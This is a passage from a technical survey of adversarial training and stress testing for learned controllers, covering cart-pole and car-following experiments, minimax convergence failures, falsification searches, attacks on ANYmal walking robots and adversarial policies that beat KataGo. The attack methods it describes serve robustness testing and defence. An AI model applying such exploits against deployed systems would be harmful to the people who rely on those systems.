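The first experiment uses a cart that moves along a track with a pole hinged on top. The defender pushes the cart with a force f and must keep the pole's angle within limits and the cart within a set distance of a moving target. The attacker moves the target and sets the friction between cart and track, both within realistic ranges. Both networks observe the same five quantities: the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and turning rate, and the target's position.

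The equations of motion are

cart's acceleration: a = (f − μv + mlω² sin θ − mg sin θ cos θ) / (M + m sin² θ)

pole's angular acceleration: (g sin θ − a cos θ) / l

where μ is the friction coefficient, v the cart's speed, m and M the masses of the pole and cart, l half the pole's length, θ the pole's angle from upright, ω its turning rate and g the acceleration due to gravity.

The attacker controls friction and the target. Friction enters the equations as −μv, so it has no effect on a cart at rest and the most effect when the defender needs to move fast. The target does not appear in the equations, but the cart has to accelerate to follow it, and the term −a cos θ means that accelerating one way tips the pole the other way. The defender therefore has to keep up with the target without accelerating so hard that the pole falls.

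After training, Bortolussi and colleagues drew 1,000 random starting states and ran the defender against the trained attacker from each for 200 steps, or 10 seconds. The defender obeyed both rules in every run. The test was stricter than the training score in one respect, because it checked each rule separately and required it to hold over the whole run, so good performance in one window could not offset poor performance in another.

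They compared the defender with a sliding mode controller, a conventional robust design that drives the system towards a chosen relation between its variables and holds it there by switching the force. In a second kind of test, the target and the friction followed fixed paths that did not react to the cart. In a 15-second sample run of this test, the defender again kept both rules. The conventional controller did worse overall, and in a few cases it broke a rule after starting from a state inside the permitted range.

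Bortolussi and colleagues point out that the controllers act only 20 times a second, which may have hurt the conventional sliding mode controller in this comparison, because it depends on fast switching. The attacker could also have skewed the result in either direction. It had learned the defender's weaknesses and not those of the conventional controller, which should favour the conventional one, but only the defender had trained against this attacker. A fairer comparison would train a new attacker against each controller.

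The defender's control signal also chattered, meaning that the force jumped rapidly back and forth. The safety scores do not show this fault. Chattering can wear out a motor, and a real motor may be unable to follow the commands. The training score depended only on the distance and the angle, so it did not penalize violent corrections more than gentle ones. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the control signal during training.

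### Following a leader under attack

The second experiment is the car-following example. Cars in a platoon usually coordinate, which requires special equipment in every vehicle. Bortolussi and colleagues instead train a controller for a single car, while the attacker controls the lead car. The tests again used 1,000 random starts and runs of 200 steps, with a classical controller for comparison.

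This time the score included a second aim, energy use, but Bortolussi and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.02. The resulting defender drove inefficiently, as expected with so small a weight, since even a large energy saving barely changes the score while each extra centimetre of margin counts almost in full. A larger weight might produce smoother driving, but in a weighted sum it would also let saved energy more easily offset a gap that is too small.

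### When the total hides a violation

The same kind of trade can happen between moments of a single run. For example, a run with window scores of 2, 2, 2 and −1 totals 5, while a run with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 1 totals 4. The first run has the higher total even though it breaks the rule and the second does not.

This can also happen under the training settings and the limits on the leader's braking. Suppose the gap must stay between 2 and 10 m and starts at 6 m, the best possible value. The leader brakes at 5 m/s² for the last 1.3 seconds of a two-second run, and the follower does nothing. The gap shrinks to just under 1.8 m, violating the rule, but the scores for the 31 windows still add up to about 85 out of a possible 124. A run that keeps the gap at a safe 4.5 m throughout scores only 77.5.

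The attacker trains on the same total, which ranks a leader that holds the follower at 4.5 m as a better attacker than one that causes the violation. It could therefore learn to hold the follower uncomfortably close for two seconds instead of causing a brief crash. The effect is weaker than the four-window example suggests, because the windows overlap. A bad reading in the middle of the run affects ten windows, though one at the last step affects only one.

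Some scores let the worst window dominate without ignoring everything else. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) uses a standard approximation called log-sum-exp. For window scores x₁ to xₙ, the approximate minimum is

−(1/β) × log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ))

A low score makes its term in the sum very large, so the worst window largely determines the result. The approximation is never above the true minimum and at most (log n)/β below it. A larger β makes the approximation more accurate, while a smaller β spreads the training signal over more windows.

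*SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different approximation. It divides the weight among the moments that are nearly tied for worst and gives none to the rest. The parameter γ sets how close a moment must be to count as nearly tied. The table shows the result of applying each method to the two short runs.

| How to combine the windows | 2, 2, 2, −1 (unsafe) | 1, 1, 1, 1 (safe) |
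|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 4 |
| Exact minimum | −1 | 1 |
| Log-sum-exp, β = 5 | −1.00 | 0.72 |
| Sparsemax, γ = 1 | −1.00 | 0.63 |

Only the sum ranks the unsafe run higher.

The two approximations differ more on complicated rules and long runs. For an "always" rule, log-sum-exp can only underestimate the score. For an "until" rule, which also involves a maximum, Damera and colleagues show that log-sum-exp can give a positive score to a trajectory that breaks the rule. A corrected version avoids this, but its training signal weakens as runs get longer. On a simulated robot arm working beside a person, the share of the corrected version's gradient that fell on the violating moments dropped from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, while the share with sparsemax stayed at 1.

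The complaint about a single rigid score was sound, but a plain sum was not the only way to address it. For safety, it seems right to focus on the worst moments, since extra room in one part of a drive cannot undo a collision in another. Damera and colleagues tested their method on planning single trajectories. Their results don't show whether it would also help when two networks are trained against each other, where a score that reacts sharply to the worst moment may make training less stable.

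### Two seconds of training, ten seconds of testing

The short training runs limit the situations either network can encounter. The leader starts at between 15 and 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 5 m/s², so at the end of a two-second run it is still moving at 5 m/s or more. It also cannot exceed 30 m/s in that time. A ten-second test allows the full range from 0 to 37 m/s, so the defender may encounter a stationary leader for the first time in the test.

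Slow errors are another weak point. If the gap starts at 6 m and shrinks by half a metre per second, it is still a comfortable 5 m after two seconds, but after ten seconds it is 1 m and the rule has long been broken. Training discourages the drift a little, because later windows score lower than earlier ones, but no training run reaches the violation.

The attacker has the same limitation. It learns to do damage within two seconds, and its training does not reward attacks that begin with several seconds of harmless driving. Running it for ten seconds in the test does not change what it learned. The 1,000 successes on the cart-pole show that the defender's policy carried over well to longer runs against this attacker, but they are much weaker evidence about attackers trained on ten-second runs.

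A more demanding test would search for new attacks after training ends. *Accelerated Stochastic Min-Max Optimization Based on Bias-corrected Momentum* (2024) does this for a simpler car-following controller. It freezes the trained controller and solves again for the lead car's most damaging sequence of accelerations, within the same limit of 5 m/s². The controller from the best training method still kept more than the minimum distance, though the solver may have missed a worse sequence.

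### Who replies last

The objective in the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues reads

min over attackers of [ max over defenders of J ]

Read literally, this formula picks the attacker first and lets the defender respond. Robust safety needs the opposite order. Picking the attacker first gives an equal or higher value, so it may overstate how safe the defender is. The problem is clearer in the paper's earlier version of the formula, where each side chooses a whole sequence of actions, because a follower that chooses last would already know all of the leader's future braking.

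The trained defender has no such foresight, because it is a fixed network that sees only the present state. Alternating updates also do not solve the formula in either order, since each side only takes small steps against the other's latest version. The slip is therefore mainly one of notation, and it is easy to make. Dawson and Fan state that the designer must commit before the adversary chooses, but then write a formula in which the designer chooses last.

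A high J under the formula as written would show only that the defender copes with the attacker it has adapted to. Bortolussi and colleagues train their defender only against the current attacker. Dawson and Fan keep a growing collection of earlier disturbances and tune their plan against all of them, which reduces the risk of adapting too narrowly.

### No worst-case guarantee

Bortolussi and colleagues say their controller can deal with adverse or unobserved scenarios, "though without any worst-case guarantee". They suggest adding a shield, a run-time check that overrides dangerous actions, and cite 2019 work by Avni and colleagues. Leung and Pavone similarly say that adversarial training on temporal-logic rules usually improves a controller but does not necessarily provide formal guarantees. Their own controller adjusts itself at run time whenever it predicts that it is about to break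 a rule.

The 1,000 successful cart-pole runs support a statistical bound on how often the defender fails, but only against the same attacker and from starting states drawn in the same way. Bortolussi and colleagues also present the attacker as useful in itself for generating hard tests, although its failure in all 1,000 runs may only mean that the attacker is weak.

The main obstacle to a proof would be covering every braking pattern that the leader could choose. Network size would be less of a problem, since Akinwande and colleagues verified a larger network. In later work, *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) follows its adversarial training with a verifier that checks the result. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) repairs learned car-following controllers and certifies them as safe for unlimited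 time, but only behind a leader that never changes speed.

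## Whether alternating training finds the worst case

Bortolussi and colleagues stopped training their attacker and defender after a fixed number of steps. Longer training might have given a stronger attacker and a safer defender, but nothing guarantees this. Training two networks in turn can cycle without settling, become unstable, or stall because neither network can find an improvement nearby.

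### Circling

Matching pennies shows how the circling starts. Suppose the controller shows heads with probability (1 + x)/2 and the adversary with probability (1 + y)/2, where x and y lie between −1 and 1. The controller's expected score is then x times y. At the equilibrium, both players show heads half the time, so x and y are zero.

When both players learn in small steps, as neural networks do, the controller keeps following the adversary. If the adversary favours heads, the controller learns to favour heads too, then the adversary drifts towards tails and the controller follows. *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) describes how, with this score and no limits on x and y, players who update at the same time spiral outwards, while players who take turns go round in a loop. With a step size of 0.1, each simultaneous update multiplies the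 distance from equilibrium by about 1.005, so a pair that starts 0.1 away is 1 away after about 460 updates.

The controller produced by such a loop depends on when training stops. If it stops at x = 0.8, the controller shows heads nine times in ten, and an adversary that always shows tails holds it to an average score of −0.8. This weakness may not be visible in the current score, because if y is zero at that moment, the score is zero, as it is at the equilibrium.

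In some games of this kind, the average of the players' choices over a long run approaches the equilibrium even though the players keep circling. That doesn't help much with neural networks, because averaging the weights of networks from different stages of training rarely gives a network that works. To stop the circling, Shugart and Altschuler propose that one player step forwards while the other steps backwards, and that they then swap. On the score xy with a step size of 0.1, each pair of updates brings the players 1% closer to equilibrium. The proof requires the score to have a single hill for the player who raises it and a single valley for the player who lowers it, which is seldom the case with neural controllers.

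Circling also occurs in games other than matching pennies. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) shows that some games have stable cycles, which draw in learners that start nearby. Learning can also stop at the wrong point. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) studies games in which x and y are the outputs of functions with adjustable weights. If such a function is flat at its current weights, those weights stop changing even when x is far from zero.

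### Improvements that are out of reach

Suppose an adversary controls the leader car and picks one constant acceleration for the whole run, while a frozen follower must keep the gap between 2 and 10 m. The follower scores 3 if the leader coasts and 0.5 if it brakes fully. If the leader accelerates fully, the follower drops more than 10 m behind and scores −0.3. An adversary that starts with gentle braking learns to brake harder and settles at 0.5. To find the violation, it would first have to brake less, and each small step that way raises the follower's score. The training log therefore shows half a metre to spare, even though the simulator contains a violation.

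The adversary has found a local best response, which no small change can improve. If no small change can improve the controller either, the pair forms a local equilibrium. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) note in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that finding the global solution is NP-hard in general. Even a local equilibrium may not exist. Their example is the score sin(x + y), with one player setting x and the other y. Wherever the score is at its highest, the player who wants it low can lower it by moving, and wherever it is at its lowest, the other player can raise it.

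Jin and colleagues argue that a local solution should respect the order of play, with the second player free to reply to each small move by the first. One of their examples, with the signs changed so that the controller sets x and wants a high score, is

J = x² − 5xy + y²

If the adversary stays at y = 0, the score is x², and the controller can raise it by moving x away from zero. But the adversary's best reply to any x is y = 2.5x, which makes the score −5.25x². When the controller accounts for that reply, its best choice is x = 0. Training against a frozen adversary therefore moves the controller away from its best choice.

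Whether simultaneous learning recovers from this depends on how fast each player learns. x and y spiral away from zero when the step sizes are equal, but toward it when the adversary's steps are twice the size of the controller's and both are small. More generally, Jin and colleagues show that when the second player learns fast enough, the stable resting points are local solutions as they define them, apart from some degenerate cases.

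### A plant with one number

The same trouble can make a controller unstable. Zhang and colleagues, who found that RARL can fail even in linear systems, give an example whose state is a single number x:

next x = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

Left alone, the state grows 2.7-fold at every step. The controller plays u = −Kx and the adversary plays w = −Lx, so training adjusts only the numbers K and L. Each step multiplies the state by

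m = 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L

and the loop is stable when m lies between −1 and 1. The cost of a step is x² + u² − 2.0736w². The controller lowers the total and the adversary raises it. The last term is the H-infinity game's penalty on pushing, here with γ = 1.44. From a starting state of 1, a stable loop has a total cost of

(1 + K² − 2.0736L²) / (1 − m²)

The equilibrium is K = −5.4957 and L = 0.8834, where m is about 0.36.

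Suppose training starts at K = −4.6 with no adversary, where m is 0.63 and the loop is stable. The adversary then learns while K stays fixed. It has no best response to this K, because as L rises towards 2.47, m approaches 1 and the cost grows without limit. The growing state adds more to the adversary's objective than the penalty on its pushes subtracts.

The algebra confirms this. If a best response to K exists, the resulting cost P solves a Riccati equation, the standard equation for such problems. For this plant it reduces to

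P² − [1 + K² + 92.16(1 − m₀²)]P + 92.16(1 + K²) = 0

where m₀ = 2.7 + 0.45K is the multiplier without an adversary and 92.16 is 2.0736 divided by 0.15². At K = −4.6 the equation is P² − 77.7P + 2042 = 0, which has no real solution. At K = −6.6 it is P² − 130.0P + 4107 = 0, whose smaller solution is about 54.1. The adversary's best response there is L = −2.56, and the loop remains stable with m = −0.65.

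So with K = −6.6, the loop does not fail even against the worst adversary for that K. But if training then freezes that adversary and trains the controller against it for long enough, the loop fails, as the last four rows show.

| Learning | K | L | m | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | −4.6 | 0 | 0.63 | 36.7 |
| Adversary | −4.6 | 2.0 | 0.93 | 103 |
| Adversary | −4.6 | 2.4 | 0.99 | 513 |
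| Controller | −6.6 | −2.56 | −0.65 | 54.1 |
| Controller | −5.0 | −2.56 | 0.07 | 12.5 |
| Controller | −4.0 | −2.56 | 0.52 | 4.6 |
| Controller | −3.0 | −2.56 | 0.97 | −54 |

The negative cost explains the second failure. The frozen adversary keeps pushing in proportion to the state and is penalised for each push. Once K rises above about −3.5, this penalty exceeds the controller's own costs, so a larger state lowers the total cost and the controller moves towards the edge of stability. An adversary that was still learning would have stopped making those pushes.

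### Letting the adversary finish first

Zhang and colleagues propose a double loop as a remedy. In the inner loop, the adversary trains until it reaches its best response to the current controller. The outer loop then changes the controller by one limited step, and the adversary starts again. Robust safety requires this order, in which each controller faces the adversary's best response before the next change.

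If each update takes the largest step that Zhang and colleagues' stability result permits, K moves from −6.6 to −5.78, −5.52 and then −5.50, close to the equilibrium. They prove that with a small enough step, every controller reached during training has a stable best response and K converges to its equilibrium value. After N updates, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as 1/N.

The theorem assumes a linear plant, a quadratic cost, exact gradients and a starting controller that already withstands its worst adversary. In the example, any K between −8.22 and −3.78 stabilises the undisturbed loop, but only values between about −6.66 and −4.95 meet that last condition. The linear-quadratic setting also differs from neural training in that, under standard conditions, every point where both gradients vanish is a global equilibrium. An adversary there can't get stuck on the wrong side of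 a hill, as the leader car's adversary did.

A poor starting controller can sometimes be repaired first. The stricter condition holds exactly when the worst-case gain, measured relative to the permitted limit, is below 1. For this plant the gain is

√(1 + K²) / [9.6(1 − |m₀|)]

which is 1.33 at K = −4.6 and 0.95 at K = −6.6. Zhang and colleagues start at −4.6, adjust K until the gain falls below 1, and only then introduce the adversary. Training then converges even when each player takes just one step at a time. In their other simulations, such shortcuts usually worked from a good start, but some runs with several adversary steps per controller step still failed. They leave open exactly which starting conditions the shortcuts need.

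Nonlinear plants have no comparably simple test of the starting controller. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) observe that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. They constrain both networks during training with a condition derived from the H-infinity gain. Their controller transferred directly from simulation to a real quadcopter and did better than a conventional one.

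### Leaders and followers in MAGICS

*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the order of play to deep networks. The method trains a controller, an adversary and a critic that estimates the score still to come. The controller and the adversary learn at the same time, but the adversary's learning rate is larger by a fixed factor. The score x² − 5xy + y² illustrates the reason for this difference.

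In MAGICS, the critic's update accounts for how the controller and adversary will change in response to its new estimates, whereas an ordinary critic's update treats both networks as fixed. Calculating that response takes second derivatives, because how much a network changes depends on how sharply its score curves.

Wang and colleagues prove that the three networks converge, with probability one, to a local equilibrium in which the adversary replies to the controller. Training must start close enough to that equilibrium, and the adversary must learn fast enough relative to the controller. The critic's learning rate must become negligible relative to the controller's, and errors in the gradients must average to zero. The proof shows that a suitable starting region exists but does not give its size.

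It also assumes that the score curves in every direction around the equilibrium. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2020) found that gradient methods can converge to local solutions where this holds, but often fail in general. Many neural networks break the assumption, including those with the common ReLU neuron. Doubling the weights into such a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged, so the score is flat in that direction.

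Wang and colleagues caution that the equilibrium in their theorem is between whole policies, with the adversary's policy chosen in reply to the controller's. In the exact worst-case safety calculation, the adversary instead responds to the controller's action at each moment, from each state. The two kinds of equilibrium coincide only in special cases, so convergence doesn't establish that the critic has learned which states are safe.

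A tournament tested the method on a pendulum that the controller must swing up and hold upright. The table gives each controller's win rate over 500 games against each adversary. "Fast adversary only" means MAGICS without the special critic update, and "equal rates" is ordinary adversarial training.

| Controller | MAGICS adversary | Fast-adversary-only adversary | Equal-rates adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
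| MAGICS | 78.8% | 67.4% | 74.6% |
| Fast adversary only | 36.4% | 40.6% | 38.2% |
| Equal rates | 59.6% | 58.0% | 53.0% |

The MAGICS controller outperformed the others against every adversary. Speeding up the adversary without changing the critic produced a worse controller than ordinary training did, so the critic's update seems to matter most here. In the first row, the adversary trained alongside the MAGICS controller was the easiest of the three for it to beat. An adversary from a weaker method was harder, so the one it trained with was clearly not the worst case.

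The advantage of MAGICS depends on the underlying learning algorithm. On a simulated two-legged runner, the MAGICS controller scored a reward of 972 against its own adversary, while the controller from ordinary adversarial training scored 409 against its own. With soft actor-critic (SAC), a stronger algorithm, the rewards were 1,444 and 1,021. On the pendulum with SAC, the three controllers performed about equally against the equal-rates adversary, winning 80% to 83% of games.

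Wang and colleagues also trained a controller for a four-legged robot with 12 motors and a 36-dimensional state. In simulation, the adversary tugged with up to 50 newtons. A person then pulled the real robot from different angles, with a peak force above 120 newtons, and the robot stayed up for the full 25 seconds. ISAACS, an earlier method from the same line of work, failed under a lower peak force. This is encouraging evidence that the training carries over to hardware and to stronger forces. But a person cannot repeat a pull exactly, and the person did not search systematically for the robot's weakest direction.

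The second derivatives increase the computation for one critic update to about 5.5 times that of an ordinary update with the simpler algorithm, and about 10.5 times with SAC. An approximation reduces the SAC figure to about 1.8 times. However, the convergence theorem requires gradient errors that average to zero, and this kind of approximation doesn't guarantee that.

### Steadier critics and gentler adversaries

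Other researchers try to make training steadier without changing the order of play. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UACER*, replace the usual pair of critics with five. When an adversary keeps changing its attacks, any single critic's estimates swing about, and averaging several reduces the swings. UACER then adds a bonus for disagreement:

estimate = average of the critics + β × their standard deviation

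The weight β starts at 1 and falls during training. If the critics estimate 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the combined estimate is 11.6 at the start and 10.3 at the end. The higher estimate early on encourages the controller to try actions whose value is uncertain.

A second method, RACER, weakens the adversary when the controller is already in trouble (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*). An unrestrained adversary tends to knock a walking robot over repeatedly, so the controller trains mostly on falls and learns little about walking. RACER computes a risk score from signs such as a low torso and subtracts it from the adversary's reward. It also penalises large disagreements between its two critics.

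Both methods build on QARL, a 2024 method that makes the adversary gradually more rational. For the results below, the researchers froze each finished controller and trained a new adversary against it. The figures are average returns over five training runs, and higher is better.

| Task | RARL | QARL | UACER | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 258 | 254 | 342 | 300 |
| Cheetah, running | 268 | 293 | 313 | 310 |
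| Hopper, hopping | 14 | 9 | 97 | – |
| Cart-pole, swinging up | 107 | 111 | 335 | – |
| Hopper, standing | 153 | 145 | – | 190 |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 498 | 498 | – | 499 |

UACER's gains are large on the two tasks where the older methods mostly failed, and its returns vary much less between runs. On the cart-pole swing-up, they varied by about 7 around the average, compared with about 183 for RARL. Training was also steadier on that task, where the average drop between successive evaluations was 17%, compared with 36% for QARL, and on the walker, where it was 1.7%, compared with 4.5%. On the cheetah, UACER's average drop was 7.7%, worse than RARL's 6.9%.

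RACER's gains are smaller and less certain. On the standing hopper it beat RARL by 37 points, but its runs varied by about 191. The effect of its critic penalty was also erratic. A weight of 0.01 improved the results on all four tasks, 0.001 made all four worse, and 0.0001 improved all four again. With five runs per setting, this pattern may be mostly chance.

Neither set of results proves that training converges or that a controller is safe. Wu and colleagues prove a theorem about UACER, but it concerns the critics' estimates and assumes that each critic is right on average. The proof also treats the average of five critics as exactly right, although averaging would only shrink independent errors to about 45% of their original size. They add that UACER inherits a guarantee of converging to equilibrium from methods including RARL, but the scalar example shows that RARL has no such general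 guarantee. The evidence for RACER is experimental, and its adversary no longer seeks the worst case because it gets less reward for attacking a controller that is about to fall.

### Convergence is not safety

Some theorems do guarantee a global equilibrium for a softened version of the game. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (ADV-0) proves that an idealised version of its training converges to a unique equilibrium. Each exact update multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor, so at a discount of 0.99 the error falls a hundredfold within about 460 updates. The theorem doesn't cover real training, which uses neural networks and approximate updates.

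The equilibrium also replaces the minimum return with a soft minimum, a kind of average, so even a perfectly converged result would overstate how well the controller does in the worst case. If two equally likely traffic paths have returns of 10 and 0, the soft minimum at a temperature of 5 is about 2.8, while the true minimum is 0.

Even an exact global equilibrium may be unsafe, because the training score and the safety rule can differ. In the earlier scalar plant example, let the state start at zero and the disturbance w stay between −1 and 1, with a safety rule that the state must stay within 0.18 of zero. With the equilibrium controller, K = −5.4957, a steady disturbance of 1 makes the state drift to 0.194 from zero, which breaks the rule. With K = −6, the control exactly cancels the present state, so the next state is −0.15w and never exceeds 0.15 in size. This controller satisfies the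 rule under every permitted disturbance, but it is not the equilibrium that training converges to.

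## How a trained controller is tested and what passing shows

After training, the controller's weights no longer change, so its worst-case score is fixed but unknown. Any simulated run, including an adversary's attack, gives only an upper bound on that score. A lower bound requires another method, such as a verifier. If three searches find scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the upper bound is 0.2, and further searches can lower it but not raise it.

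The adversary from training usually gives the weakest of these bounds because the controller has already adapted to it. The 1,000 cart-pole runs by Bortolussi and colleagues were a test of this kind.

A better test tries to estimate what game researchers call a policy's exploitability, which measures how badly it does against its worst possible opponent. Computing this exactly requires searching the entire game tree, which is impossible for large games. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, therefore train an opponent against the fixed policy, using search and reinforcement learning. In small games, where they could compute the exact value, their estimate converged to it. In large games, the trained opponent learned to exploit even a strong agent built with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing method, but nobody knows how much worse the agent would have done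 against a perfect opponent.

### Training a fresh adversary

The same test works for controllers. The tester freezes the controller and trains a new adversary from random weights until the score stops falling. The tester repeats this from several starting points and keeps the lowest score, because an average can hide a violation. If five adversaries reach 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, −0.1 and 0.8, the average is 0.66, even though the fourth has found a violation.

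Training the adversary from several starts matters because a single run can settle on a poor attack. If each run has a 20% chance of finding a particular failure, five runs will all miss it about a third of the time, and twenty runs will all miss it about 1% of the time. The tester doesn't know this probability, so they can't tell how many runs are enough.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a test in the fighting game Street Fighter. The test freezes each trained fighter, trains an opponent against it until convergence, and uses the opponent's success rate to estimate exploitability, with three random seeds. Fighters trained by methods that pit agents against each other were mostly harder to exploit than one trained alone. Human players still beat the trained fighters rather consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and throwing a well-timed low kick.

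### Searching for a failure directly

A tester can also search for bad disturbances without training a network. The simplest method is a sweep, which runs the controller at every point on a grid of physical parameters, as Pinto and colleagues did with mass and friction. A grid of 20 masses and 20 frictions takes 400 runs, but a grid with 20 values for each of ten parameters takes about 10 trillion. Each parameter also stays constant during a run, so a sweep misses failures that depend on a change at the wrong moment.

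Gradient descent handles many more dimensions. In a differentiable simulator, it can adjust all 200 of the leader car's braking values after one run, whereas nudging them one at a time would take 200 extra runs per step.

When a simulator doesn't provide gradients, testers can use methods that need only the final score. The cross-entropy method draws, say, 100 braking patterns at random, keeps the ten with the lowest scores, and shifts the distribution towards those ten before drawing again. It is simple and tolerates noise. However, if two kinds of braking cause a crash, the distribution may narrow to one and stop producing the other.

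Simulated annealing makes random changes to a single disturbance. As Corso and colleagues explain in their survey of such methods, it always accepts a change that lowers the score and accepts one that raises it with probability

exp(−β × increase in score)

Accepting some bad changes lets the search escape a dead end. In the earlier leader-car example, the adversary settled on full braking, at a score of 0.5, and could reach the violation only by passing through coasting, at a score of 3. The search accepts a jump from 0.5 to 3 about 8% of the time with β = 1, but only about once in 72 billion attempts with β = 10. β can therefore determine whether the test finds the violation.

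The tester must also decide how often the disturbance may change. Corso and colleagues cite 2018 work by Aerts and others in which the frequency of the disturbance affected whether a search found a failure. Their remedy is to search over both the length and the values of the disturbance sequence.

A failure that requires a very improbable disturbance may not be worth fixing, so adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of the most severe one. It needs a model that gives the probability of each disturbance. At each step, the adversary's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Suppose ten steps of mild braking, each with probability 0.1, cause a crash, and so do four steps of hard braking, each with probability 0.001. The first sequence has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and the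 second 10⁻¹², so the mild braking gives a higher total reward. This result is also one-sided, since the search may have missed a more likely failure.

Corso and colleagues discuss measures of coverage that a tester could use to decide when to stop. For one of these, the tester lays a grid over the space of disturbances and checks how close the tested points come to each grid point. This is informative for two or three parameters, but for 200 braking values, even three grid points per value would give the same 3²⁰⁰ sequences that made exhaustive testing hopeless.

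### How gradients can hide a failure

A gradient shows which small change lowers the score, but sometimes no small change does. Suppose the follower starts 4 m behind the leader, must stay at least 2 m behind, and widens the gap to 6 m within a few seconds. If the leader then brakes gently, the gap falls to 5 m, and the smallest margin in the run is still the 2 m at the start. Braking slightly harder does not change that minimum, so the gradient is zero and the search stops at once, even if full braking would have caused a crash.

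With a smooth approximation such as log-sum-exp, the gradient is no longer zero, but it can still be small enough that a search stops as if it had converged. At β = 5, for example, a later moment with a margin of 3 m gets only about 0.7% of the weight when the start has a margin of 2 m.

The controller itself can also flatten the gradient. Suppose an attacker falsifies the measured gap when the controller is already braking fully. A small change in the false reading leaves the brakes fully on. A large change might release them, but the gradient at the current reading does not show this.

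Adversarial training can make a controller's failures harder for a gradient search to find. A controller trained against an adversary that follows gradients can raise its score either by becoming safer or by responding in a way that leaves the adversary without a useful gradient, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. A sensible check is to run a search that uses no gradients, with many random restarts. If this search finds a lower score than the gradient search did, the gradients were misleading, but if it doesn't, both searches may have missed the same failure.

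Leung and Pavone describe a common training loop that retrains the controller on each failure a search finds and stops when the search finds no more. If the search is weak, the loop stops early, and the controller looks finished but still has failures that the search missed.

### Attacks on walking robots

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied a learned adversary to neural controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The first was a simple controller that walks without seeing the terrain. In simulation, it walked across flat ground at 0.4 m/s while the adversary pushed the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis.

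None of the four standard tests (constant pushes, changing pushes, maximum pushes in random directions, and short impacts) made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. The learned adversary made it fall every time.

People did little better than the random tests. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with a joystick, and three succeeded. Their attacks took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average, while an adversary limited to similar information and a similar rate of action took 1.4 seconds.

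The second controller was much tougher. A team had used it to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in tunnels and caves. Shi and colleagues limited the attacks based on field experience. The adversary could change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s, shift the robot's estimate of its tilt and heading by up to 3°, and push the feet with up to 15 newtons. It could change each value by only a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 s. Within these limits, no single kind of attack toppled the robot, but any two together did, so testing each kind separately would have missed the failures.

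They then replayed an attack on the physical robot, using only false commands and false orientation data. In both simulation and the physical test, the robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3° and stayed upright with errors of up to 2°. The robot's ordinary estimation error reached almost 3° on flat indoor ground, so the size of the attack was realistic. Its timing was less realistic, because natural errors would have to occur in the same harmful order.

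The adversary's ability to make the robot fall depended on how it was rewarded. When Shi and colleagues gave it the negative of the robot's own reward, as in a zero-sum game, it failed to make the robot fall. Most of that reward is for things like tracking the commanded speed and keeping joint torques low, so the adversary gained more by making the robot walk badly than by making it fall. They instead penalised the adversary for every step on which the robot stayed up, and gave it extra rewards for tilting and shaking the robot. A failed attack may therefore show only that the adversary's reward favoured something other than a fall. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a later study on a simulated ANYmal, uses the negative of the robot's reward, so a drop in that reward can mean slow or wasteful walking as well as a fall.

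Shi and colleagues also retrained the controllers and attacked them again. They first trained the simple controller to withstand an adversary that could push only towards one side. A new adversary, allowed to push towards both sides, then succeeded by pushing towards the side left out of the training.

Shi and colleagues trained the competition controller with all three kinds of attack, using the adversary in 5% of cases and random disturbances in the rest. The new adversary failed against this controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and the physical robot also withstood the attacks. Tracking accuracy hardly changed. This is the most encouraging result here for adversarial training, and it deserves some weight because the same kind of search had beaten the original controller. But they observe that each training run of their adversary converges to one particular attack, so a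 few failed runs leave other attacks untried.

### Defended Go programs

Researchers have repeated the cycle of attack, defence and new attack most thoroughly in the board game Go. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) revealed a weakness that nobody was known to have exploited before. Its adversaries play poor Go, but they lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones that it wrongly treats as safe, then capture the ring. The original "cyclic" adversary won 97% of games.

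*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had added hand-written examples of the attack to its training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained a victim and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the usual network design. They then trained new adversaries against each frozen program. "Search" in the table is the number of look-ahead steps the defended program takes for each move, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64.

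| Defence | New adversary | Search | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
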